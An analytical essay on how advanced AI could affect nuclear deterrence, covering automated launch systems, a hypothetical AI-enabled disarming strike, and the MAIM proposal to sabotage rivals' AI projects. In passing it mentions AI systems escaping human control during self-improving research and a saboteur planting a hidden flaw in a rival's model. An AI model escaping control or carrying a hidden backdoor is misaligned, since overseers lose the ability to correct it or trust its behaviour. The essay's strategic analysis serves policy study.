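On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely showed American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. Perimeter would not have reacted to this error, because its sensors had to detect actual explosions first. The imaginary system in the Estonia experiment would be much more dangerous, since it would fire as soon as its sensors detected missiles or aircraft.

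Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every 20 years on average. If officers reject 99 out of 100 false alarms, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years is about 1.5 per cent. If the system launches automatically, the chance is about 78 per cent. AI might make false alarms rarer, but engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no data from a real nuclear war, and it could fail in a situation the simulations left out.

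Keeping an officer in charge may help less than it seems to, because people tend to trust machines too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's identification of targets.

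Hackers could set off an automatic launch system or stop it from working. A third country might even try to start a war between two of its enemies by setting one off. Goldstein and Salib describe a design in which the weapons launch unless leaders regularly send a coded message to hold fire. An attacker who cut the command network would then cause the retaliation it was trying to prevent, but an ordinary breakdown could also cause a launch. If the code had to arrive every day and failed to arrive once in a million times, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years would be about 1 per cent.

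They also imagine a weaker state threatening to explode a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which might cause a nuclear winter. No missile shield could stop the explosion. But the threat would require a large stockpile, and it is hard to believe unless a machine controls the explosion, because carrying it out would harm the whole world, including the state that made the threat.

Automation also makes it easy to bluff. Everyone can see a driver throw away a steering wheel, but a rival cannot easily see whether software exists, is switched on or has a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate its system or stake its reputation on public statements. Even a doubtful claim might help deter an attack. If an attacker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an automatic system is real, and a 10 per cent chance that human leaders would retaliate without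 one, it should put w at 37 per cent.

The great advantage of this kind of bluff over a real system is that it cannot launch by mistake. But an AI leader may have good enough spies to find out that no system exists. Its rivals might also believe the bluff and build real systems of their own.

Automation does little to deter small steps, because a machine needs an exact trigger. The AI leader can stop just short of a trigger the state publishes, and may unknowingly cross one it keeps secret. A trigger low enough to cover every small step, such as the seizure of a reef, would also make an accidental war far more likely.

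### Who is most likely to automate

Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, argues that whether a state automates nuclear launch depends mainly on how much it trusts its ability to strike back. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in an attack may think automation is worth the risks, while one confident that its weapons would survive has little reason to accept them. He names North Korea and Pakistan as likely candidates for automation, and he thinks Russia's conventional weakness may explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

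The type of government may matter too. An autocrat who authorises a general to launch nuclear weapons gives enormous power to a possible rival, who could stage a coup, which a machine cannot do. Horowitz expects that distrust of their own soldiers could make autocrats more willing to use AI in dangerous ways, although they also dislike giving up control.

Horowitz takes the opposite case seriously, because armed forces want weapons that work and test them thoroughly, and leaders rarely want to limit their own choices in a crisis. He says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. What is known about the United States fits his argument. It has a secure second strike, and Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was clearly "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Americans who do want automation start from the fear that Horowitz describes.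 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American dead hand because faster and stealthier weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised their proposal.

If Horowitz is right, the danger would grow as the gap in AI widens. Each improvement in an AI leader's ability to find submarines, track launchers or break into command networks would give its rivals another reason to automate launch. Their systems would probably also be less reliable than the leader's, because their AI would be worse. A software error could then cause a rival to launch a nuclear attack on the leader, even if the leader had no plans to attack it.

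Some governments have begun to limit AI's role in nuclear launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear launch. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not. Horowitz suggests a wider agreement on human control, but acknowledges that the states least sure of their second strike may be the least willing to sign. To get them to sign, an AI leader might have to offer limits on its missile defences or on its tracking of their weapons.

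## A complete disarming strike by an AI leader: the scenario and the replies

An AI leader that wanted to be safe from nuclear retaliation could try to find submarines, track launchers, block launch orders and shoot down missiles, all in one strike. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, worked out such a plan in 2026. He asks whether it could work technically, not whether any government would choose it.

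Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear deterrence should survive advances in AI. They published before Pimpale, so they do not discuss his figures, but they dispute most of what his plan depends on.

### A strike in peacetime

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then, AI does nearly all programming and routine office work, though it need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead in AI. He thinks no other country has both the AI industry and the budget to attempt the strike, and he treats Russia only as a possible target.

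The strike comes without warning, because in peacetime most nuclear weapons are in places the attacker already knows: silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. Only a handful of submarines at sea are hidden. Pimpale lists six things the attacker must do:

1. Stop the victim from launching on warning.
2. Find and destroy the submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos.
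5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale draws on a 2006 study by Lieber and Press of an American strike on Russia for the opening attack. They assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets. Missiles from submarines near the coast would hit garrisons and airfields within minutes. More submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers would start on the silos, followed shortly by land-based missiles. To have enough submarines in position, the US Navy would keep some at sea past their return date while their replacements sailed on schedule, so Russia would notice only that a few boats were late. The United States now deploys only about 1,800 warheads, so it would have to take more out of storage or use fewer per target. Pimpale expects better accuracy to reduce the number needed.

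To stop the victim from launching on warning, the attacker only has to delay one step between the first alert and the launch for long enough. It could hack the network, kill the leaders or make them unsure who is attacking. Pimpale considers this the part of the plan that depends least on AI and suspects that most governments would wait for at least one explosion before retaliating in full.

The sixth requirement is political, but he thinks technology could make it easier to meet. If warheads landed within a few metres of their targets, very small ones could destroy silos, and the death toll might fall from millions to tens of thousands. This works only if the attacker knows the target's exact position. Destroying a truck-mounted launcher that could be anywhere in several hundred square kilometres takes large explosions, so the strike would kill far fewer people only if it hit the launchers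 while they were in their garrisons.

### What must succeed and what is a backup

If the attacker must succeed at all five military tasks to escape retaliation, and has an independent 95 per cent chance of success at each, its chance of escaping is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. Few leaders would accept the remaining 23 per cent risk of losing cities.

But missile defence matters only if one of the other four tasks fails. All four succeed 81 per cent of the time. If missile defence stops every surviving missile in 95 per cent of the remaining cases, the attack's chance of success rises to 99 per cent. Retaliation would then deter the attack only if it threatened about a hundred times as much harm as the attacker stood to gain, compared with a little over four times when all five tasks had to succeed.

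| Assumption | Chance of escaping retaliation |
|---|---|
| All five tasks must succeed | 77% |
| The shield catches all leftovers half the time | 91% |
| The shield catches all leftovers 95% of the time | 99% |
| The other four tasks succeed or fail together, and the shield cannot stop a whole arsenal | 95% |

This is why Pimpale says that missile defence makes the scheme viable. But he expects a few dozen missiles to survive the strike, and a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all is a very high standard. A shield that stopped each of 24 missiles with 95 per cent reliability would stop all of them only 29 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, it would have to stop each missile with 99.8 per cent reliability.

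The failures would also tend to happen together. If the victim learned of the attack a day early, it could disperse its trucks, send more submarines to sea and prepare its silos to fire. The shield would then face a nearly intact arsenal, which Pimpale agrees it probably could not stop. The last row of the table assumes that a single cause, such as lost surprise, determines whether all four tasks succeed or fail. The risk of retaliation is then 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the shield does not reduce it.

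The most serious weakness in the plan is that surprise and missile defence work against each other. A surprise strike would catch the rival's launchers in their garrisons, but nobody can hide the deployment of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival that saw them being deployed would have years to put its forces on higher alert. Pimpale recognises this and says missile defence better suits a leader that builds openly and uses its superiority to make demands without firing. An open build-up gives the rival more time to respond, though he expects the leader to overcome each new countermeasure faster than the rival can invent another. The rival might also fail to stay on high alert for years, which is expensive and increases the risk of accidents.

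The attacker's odds worsen again if the victim has nuclear-armed allies. China might have to disarm Britain and France as well as the United States. If it had a 95 per cent chance of disarming each country, its chance of disarming all three would be about 86 per cent. Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France would retaliate on America's behalf, but an attacker could hardly assume that they wouldn't.

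### A strike nobody can rehearse

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty". The president would have to decide whether to believe this before launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Suppose he thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Chinese decoys had fooled the system, and an even chance of retaliation if they had. He would then put the risk of retaliation at no less than 5 per cent, whatever level of certainty the system reported.

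Engineers normally settle such doubts by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. But a disarming strike has to work the first time, against every submarine, launcher and silo at once.

An attacker could test parts of the plan. It could track Chinese submarines for a year without firing, and check its records against satellite images of the boats returning to port. The US Navy gained this kind of confidence in the Cold War. But the attacker could not check how its sensors would perform against decoys that China was saving for a war, or whether its malware would silence the real command network. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that rivals could deliberately distort their own missile tests, so that an AI system trained on the observations would learn the wrong lessons. The objection is therefore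 stronger against the strike as a whole than against the tracking beforehand.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect rivals to adapt, often with simple measures that don't require advanced AI, such as nets over roads and faster trucks. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres deep in rock, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the nuclear strategist Edward Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine".

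Even a confident leader might not attack. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use them to disarm it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' beliefs about what the public would tolerate and to their fear of starting another war. He also thinks leaders find nuclear war easier to picture than life under a rival's superior AI, and so would fear a failed strike more than losing the AI race. That may be true of most leaders, but one who was sure a rival would soon dominate the world might fear losing the race more.

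### How long a lead would have to last

Pimpale estimates that an AI leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead to be able to disarm its rival. He puts the American lead over China in 2026 at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. China's greater industrial capacity would help it if advanced AI took longer to arrive.

At present, then, China would reach any given level of AI long before the United States could finish building what that level made possible. Pimpale gives two reasons the gap might grow. AI could help the leader develop better AI, so a small lead compounds. Secrecy could also increase. He suspects leading companies are close together now because researchers who change jobs take their employers' methods with them. Governments might stop this once they treated AI as a military secret.

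The length of a lead matters only in comparison with how fast each side can build. The weaker side is exposed for roughly

delay + response time − attack time

where the delay is how long it waits before responding, the response time is how long its countermeasure takes to build, and the attack time is how long the leader needs to build its own systems. The table uses four years for the attack, the middle of Pimpale's range for missile defence, and two years, his fastest breakout. It allows one year for decoys and nets, which is a guess, and six for a new class of submarine. Silos get five years, roughly what China needed for its new fields.

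| Delay | Attack time | Exposed until decoys are ready | Until new silos are ready | Until new submarines are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 years | Not exposed | 19 months | 31 months |
| 7 months | 2 years | Not exposed | 43 months | 55 months |
| 3 years | 4 years | Not exposed | 48 months | 60 months |
| 3 years | 2 years | 24 months | 72 months | 84 months |

New silos and submarines arrive too late in every case, so the weaker state would have to rely on the weapons it already had and on countermeasures it could deploy quickly. In a fast race, much would depend on whether decoys designed with weaker AI could fool sensors designed with stronger AI, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

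Some people expect AI progress to be far faster than Pimpale assumes. The online essay *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* accepts that past technology changed slowly enough for rivals to protect their retaliatory forces, but argues that AI that improves itself and automates military research could put the United States years or even centuries ahead. Winter-Levy agrees that rapid progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability if rivals could not adapt fast enough.

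Faster research does not speed up everything else by the same amount. If a ten-year weapons programme consists of six years of design and analysis and four years of building and testing, AI that made the design work ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years. Even if design took no time, the leader would have to build and test twice as fast to finish in two years. Pimpale accepts that research eventually has to wait for experiments, and that manufacturing large numbers of interceptors depends on practical knowledge that AI may not automate. Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that widely useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread.

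How long the weaker side waits depends on what it can see. In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute essay points out that there is no equivalent way to detect a rival's breakthrough in AI. If the United States suddenly became much better at analysing satellite images it already collected, China might not find out. But it would notice new satellites, fleets of underwater drones and rows of interceptors. Pimpale thinks a planned American radar constellation could help find submarines, and its first satellite is due to launch in 2028.

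### How much damage an attacker would accept

In all these odds, a strike counts as a failure if a single warhead survives. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over that standard. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

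Whether a disarming strike is likely to succeed can depend on how many cities the leader is willing to lose. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads, 31 would remain. If a shield then stopped each one with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that none would get through would be only about 20 per cent, but the chance that no more than two would get through would be about 80 per cent.

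Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to accept such losses. A leader might also refuse to risk two cities over Taiwan but risk them for lasting control over every rival. AI could weaken deterrence against that kind of leader even without making a perfect strike possible.

### What a cornered state could do

A state that saw its deterrent failing could turn to more dangerous forms of retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, since AI-guided drones could assassinate a president who alone had that power. A state might also automate its launch or threaten to explode a hidden stockpile at home. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that AI could disarm nuclear arsenals, because the weapons are technologically simple and not connected to networks, but they concede that it might break into the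 systems that carry launch orders.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention that a state could also get around a missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country before a war. A leader that feared this would have to search its ports and cities as well as watch the sky. But the devices would be hard to control, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

Pimpale considers bombs designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible. The weaker state would set them off on its own territory, so it would need no missiles. He estimates they might kill from tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country, depending on the number of bombs and how well that country had prepared. Most of the fallout would land near the explosions and kill the weaker state's own citizens and neighbours. The bombs would also be in fixed places, where a surprise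 attack could destroy them. Pimpale still thinks they could deter an AI leader, though the threat would be hard to believe unless the weaker state's government had already lost nearly everything.

### Acting on fear alone

A government may act even if it misjudges the danger. Pimpale expects rivals to respond before anyone has completed a disarming force, by building more weapons, shortening the time they allow for decisions and relying more on launch on warning. Shanahan also warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence, though AI is not the only cause of these gaps.

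The weaker side might also attack early. An all-out nuclear attack would rarely make sense, because the leader could still destroy it in return. A limited attack on the leader's new satellites could be more tempting. Suppose the weaker state counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and being disarmed as a loss of 80. If attacking the satellites would prevent its disarmament but carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss would be 20. The attack would look worthwhile if the state put its chance of being disarmed above 25 per cent. A government that overestimated its rival's AI could put the chance that high when it was really close to zero.

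The leader has a similar problem if it expects its advantage to be brief, because it could lose the chance to disarm its rival by waiting. But uncertainty can also restrain both sides. The Modern War Institute essay notes that a state unsure of the nuclear balance may race to build weapons but hesitate to strike first. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful when talking about the need to win a race for a decisive AI weapon, since rivals may believe them.

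Both sides would be better off with a treaty than with an arms race or a war. But Pimpale expects the leader to demand terms that reflect the power it will have in a few years, which would look outrageous to a rival that was still nearly its equal. The rival would also fear that the leader might break the treaty once its lead had grown. He suggests that the leader could put valuable technology, such as its previous generation of missile designs or AI models, in escrow, and the rival would receive it if the leader cheated. This would reassure the rival only if someone the leader could not overrule held the technology, and if it remained useful against whatever the leader had built since.

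## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that fears losing its deterrent to a rival's AI could try to stop the rival from building that AI. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this idea, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete.

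The project in question would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Rivals would have two reasons to fear it. The state that built it might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. A promise to use the AI peacefully addresses only the first fear.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the target a chance to back down after each one:

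1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage degrades training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres.
4. Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities hit targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes measures to keep deterrence stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would eventually let rivals inspect the sites. They would also avoid protecting their own AI projects so well that rivals could no longer sabotage them.

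The original paper claims that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to attack. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the same three authors, instead expects MAIM to "become the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. This more cautious claim fits the evidence better. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing thinks this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition with no sudden defeat.

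### Denial or punishment

Sabotage that only stops a project is deterrence by denial, because the leader loses nothing but the project. It becomes punishment if it does the leader further harm, for instance by destroying power stations that also serve cities. David Abecassis draws this distinction in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He classes most of the escalation ladder as denial and only the wider hostilities at the top as punishment.

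Denial alone gives the leader little reason to hold back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 units to the leader and a failed project would leave it 100 units worse off. The leader should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than about a 91 per cent chance of success. If the attacks also did 500 units of damage elsewhere, whether or not they stopped the project, a chance of about 45 per cent would be enough to deter it. A saboteur that doubts its own skill therefore has a reason to threaten punishment as well, although punishment is more likely than denial to start a war.

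Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if the leader carries on with its project. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

Slowing the leader would greatly help a state that needs time to protect its nuclear forces. In the earlier calculation, a weaker state seven months behind would be vulnerable for 19 months while it built new silos. Sabotage that delayed the leader by a year would cut that to seven months. But the state gains this time only by carrying out the sabotage, and if it has to do that, its threat has failed as a deterrent.

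### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a state using software to sabotage another state's strategic project. The malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, until many broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

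Experts still dispute how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. This fits Abecassis's figure that Stuxnet hit 11 per cent of possible targets. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the attacks had temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, or about a fifth. The two estimates differ mainly because the first is a share of all installed centrifuges and the second is a share of only those running. Centrifuges of this type also often broke down on their own, so Stuxnet may not have caused every failure.

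The length of the delay is even less certain. According to the same New York Times report, Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the supposed attack, and that the attack may have helped Iran by making it more careful. Both sides could be partly right, since the programme could have grown more slowly than it would have without Stuxnet, but nobody can observe how fast that would have been.

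Damage on Stuxnet's scale would barely slow an AI project. If a saboteur destroyed 11 per cent of the chips and the work moved to the rest, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. To double its length, the saboteur would have to destroy half the chips. Abecassis adds that it would be hard to reach all of an AI project's hardware with one piece of malware, because the hardware may come from several manufacturers and belong to several operators, and that the operators could cut the power once they noticed an attack.

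Corrupting the training run might do more harm than breaking chips, but to set developers back by months, the damage would have to be subtle enough to escape notice for months. Developers watch a model's performance closely while it trains, and they can go back to a copy saved before the damage, so interference that goes unnoticed for ten days sets them back roughly ten days.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests an easier method. A saboteur could insert a hidden flaw in a rival's AI, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might be afraid to use the AI in its armed forces. Making the claim takes almost no effort, but a leader that could inspect its own models thoroughly would eventually stop believing it.

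### Seeing a dangerous project

States can attack a dangerous project only if they know it exists. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks this is the greatest weakness of MAIM. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but these counts may be a poor guide to an AI's capabilities. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much, and satellites can detect little of either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones.

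Arnold also expects the work to spread across many laboratories, which would strain any intelligence service's resources. Governments would try to hide their progress and might plant false reports. Even careful observation could cause trouble, because a rival cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to measure its AI or steal it.

A government that observes its rivals poorly might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose one in 20 large projects is dangerous, and an intelligence service recognises nine in ten dangerous projects but also raises the alarm over one in ten harmless ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false. For example, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

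Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which might frighten a government into attacking whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They are right about the fear, but a doctrine of sabotage would also give governments plans and an excuse to act on it. Their better answer is that inspections could reduce false alarms, and they think the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see a project before it can credibly threaten to attack it. Without that visibility, the state would have to threaten something else that it can already see, which would be deterrence by punishment.

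American laboratories have since made part of their progress much easier to follow. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

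These figures would be more useful than a count of chips to a rival deciding when to worry. But the companies measure themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The companies also publish the figures voluntarily, and a company that expected a high number to provoke an attack would have a reason to stop publishing or to report a lower number.

### Drawing a red line

A red line is the point at which a state says it will respond. Hendrycks and his colleagues favour drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They consider this the most plausible route to dominance through AI, and think it could also lead to a loss of control.

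Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late. Once a state has AI that can do the research alone, a recursion is close, and rivals would have little room for error. He also doubts that anyone could tell exactly when the leader had crossed the line. AI takes over research gradually, so the leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it considerably after training.

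According to Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, but people still supervise the work. A rival could not identify the month in which AI-assisted research became dangerous. If it threatened sabotage once the share reached 50 per cent, the leader could stop at 49 or change how it measured the share.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

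These examples are weaker than they look because attacking a power grid and flying into another country's airspace are plainly hostile, so a state knows roughly what to avoid. Companies do AI research openly every day. A leader that cannot tell which part of this ordinary work would provoke an attack will be tempted to ignore the threat, because the alternative is to stop most of the work.

Early, limited sabotage could make the line clearer by showing the leader what its rival objects to, but only if the leader knows who did it. A leader that thinks its training run failed because of a software bug receives no warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require attribution, because any risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive. Their argument holds for denial but not for sabotage meant as a warning.

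Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, around things rivals can see, such as advanced chip factories or very large concentrations of computing power. This line would be easier to monitor but would also rule out many harmless uses of AI, so the leader would give up more by respecting it.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

Nuclear deterrence works largely because an attack is unmistakable and the response is devastating. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare it point by point with deterrence based on threats to sabotage a rival's AI project.

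| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear trigger | AI improves gradually |
| Sensors can see missiles coming | A state may hide a project, or rivals may misjudge it |
| The victim usually knows who attacked | Attackers may be hard to identify |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a response would survive an attack by advanced AI |
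| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | The leader may rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Both sides understand the system | Few governments have accepted it |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is pre-emption, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. States would attack a project to stop it from threatening them, without waiting for the leader to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison was more encouraging in September 2025 than a few months later, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas a state that sabotaged American or Chinese AI would be attacking a nuclear power.

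The leader could threaten to retaliate for the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of ambiguous threat to show that vague red lines can work. If it has protected the American power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

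A government that expected to lose its independence might still take the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to human-level AI, shows why it might feel that it had no choice. In the nuclear case, the model gives the smallest prize that would justify a first strike as

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of working, but only about 12 when the chance is 90 per cent. The threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. In the AI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike, so waiting is dangerous.

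That assumption is too strong for a race between nuclear powers. The loser would still have its nuclear weapons when the leader's AI was ready, and Pimpale expects the leader to need another two to five years before it could disarm the loser. A state that trusts its nuclear forces therefore has less reason to sabotage a rival early than a state that doubts its forces or has none. Russia might be especially tempted to act early because its own AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's AI.

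Delaney estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is about 25 per cent. His numbers also imply a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause such a delay but the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to a major war. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that sabotage could work or escalate under similar conditions.

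Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. A crisis over an issue other than AI would make this suspicion worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would increase the chance of a Taiwan crisis turning into war. Conversely, Delaney argues that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

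Better communication could prevent some of these mistakes. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If a Chinese data centre failed suddenly, Beijing could use such a channel to ask whether Washington was responsible before retaliating, though Washington might lie. The channel also gives the two governments somewhere to discuss an agreement on which AI projects are too dangerous, though it falls well short of one itself.

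The leader can also make sabotage less attractive by giving its rivals less to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might avoid a preventive war just by making its adversaries more confident that it would not use its AI to crush them. One way to do this, which Delaney mentions, is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But rivals would need a way to check that the systems had been trained this way, and the United States could retrain them later. Restraint also would not reassure a rival that mainly feared an AI nobody could control.

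### Hiding and protecting the data centres

Advanced AI projects are still easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is also poor, and states could interrupt the supply of chips.

Mazarr nevertheless doubts that either the United States or China could stop the other's AI by force without using nuclear weapons, because each has hundreds of AI-related targets on its territory. This conflicts less with Hendrycks and Khoja's view than it seems to, because interrupting one training run may require hitting only a few sites, while keeping the leader from trying again requires damaging much of an industry.

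Spreading a project across more sites makes it harder to stop, but sabotage could still slow it enough for the leader to lose its lead. If the leader used ten data centres and an attack had an 80 per cent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all ten would be about 11 per cent. On average, however, only two would survive, and a month's work would take five months on the remaining chips.

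A nuclear explosion high above the United States could damage electronics across much of the country. Delaney lists this as the most extreme option and thinks it could set AI back by years. But it would also damage everything else that runs on electricity, so it would be punishment on a vast scale. China would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

The stabilising measures would require a leader to limit its own security. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. It is hard to see how engineers could build this, because terrorists and criminals could exploit the same flaws as rival states. A company would also struggle to explain to its investors why it had left a flaw open for Chinese intelligence.

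Other RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that nobody would gain much by attacking it. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

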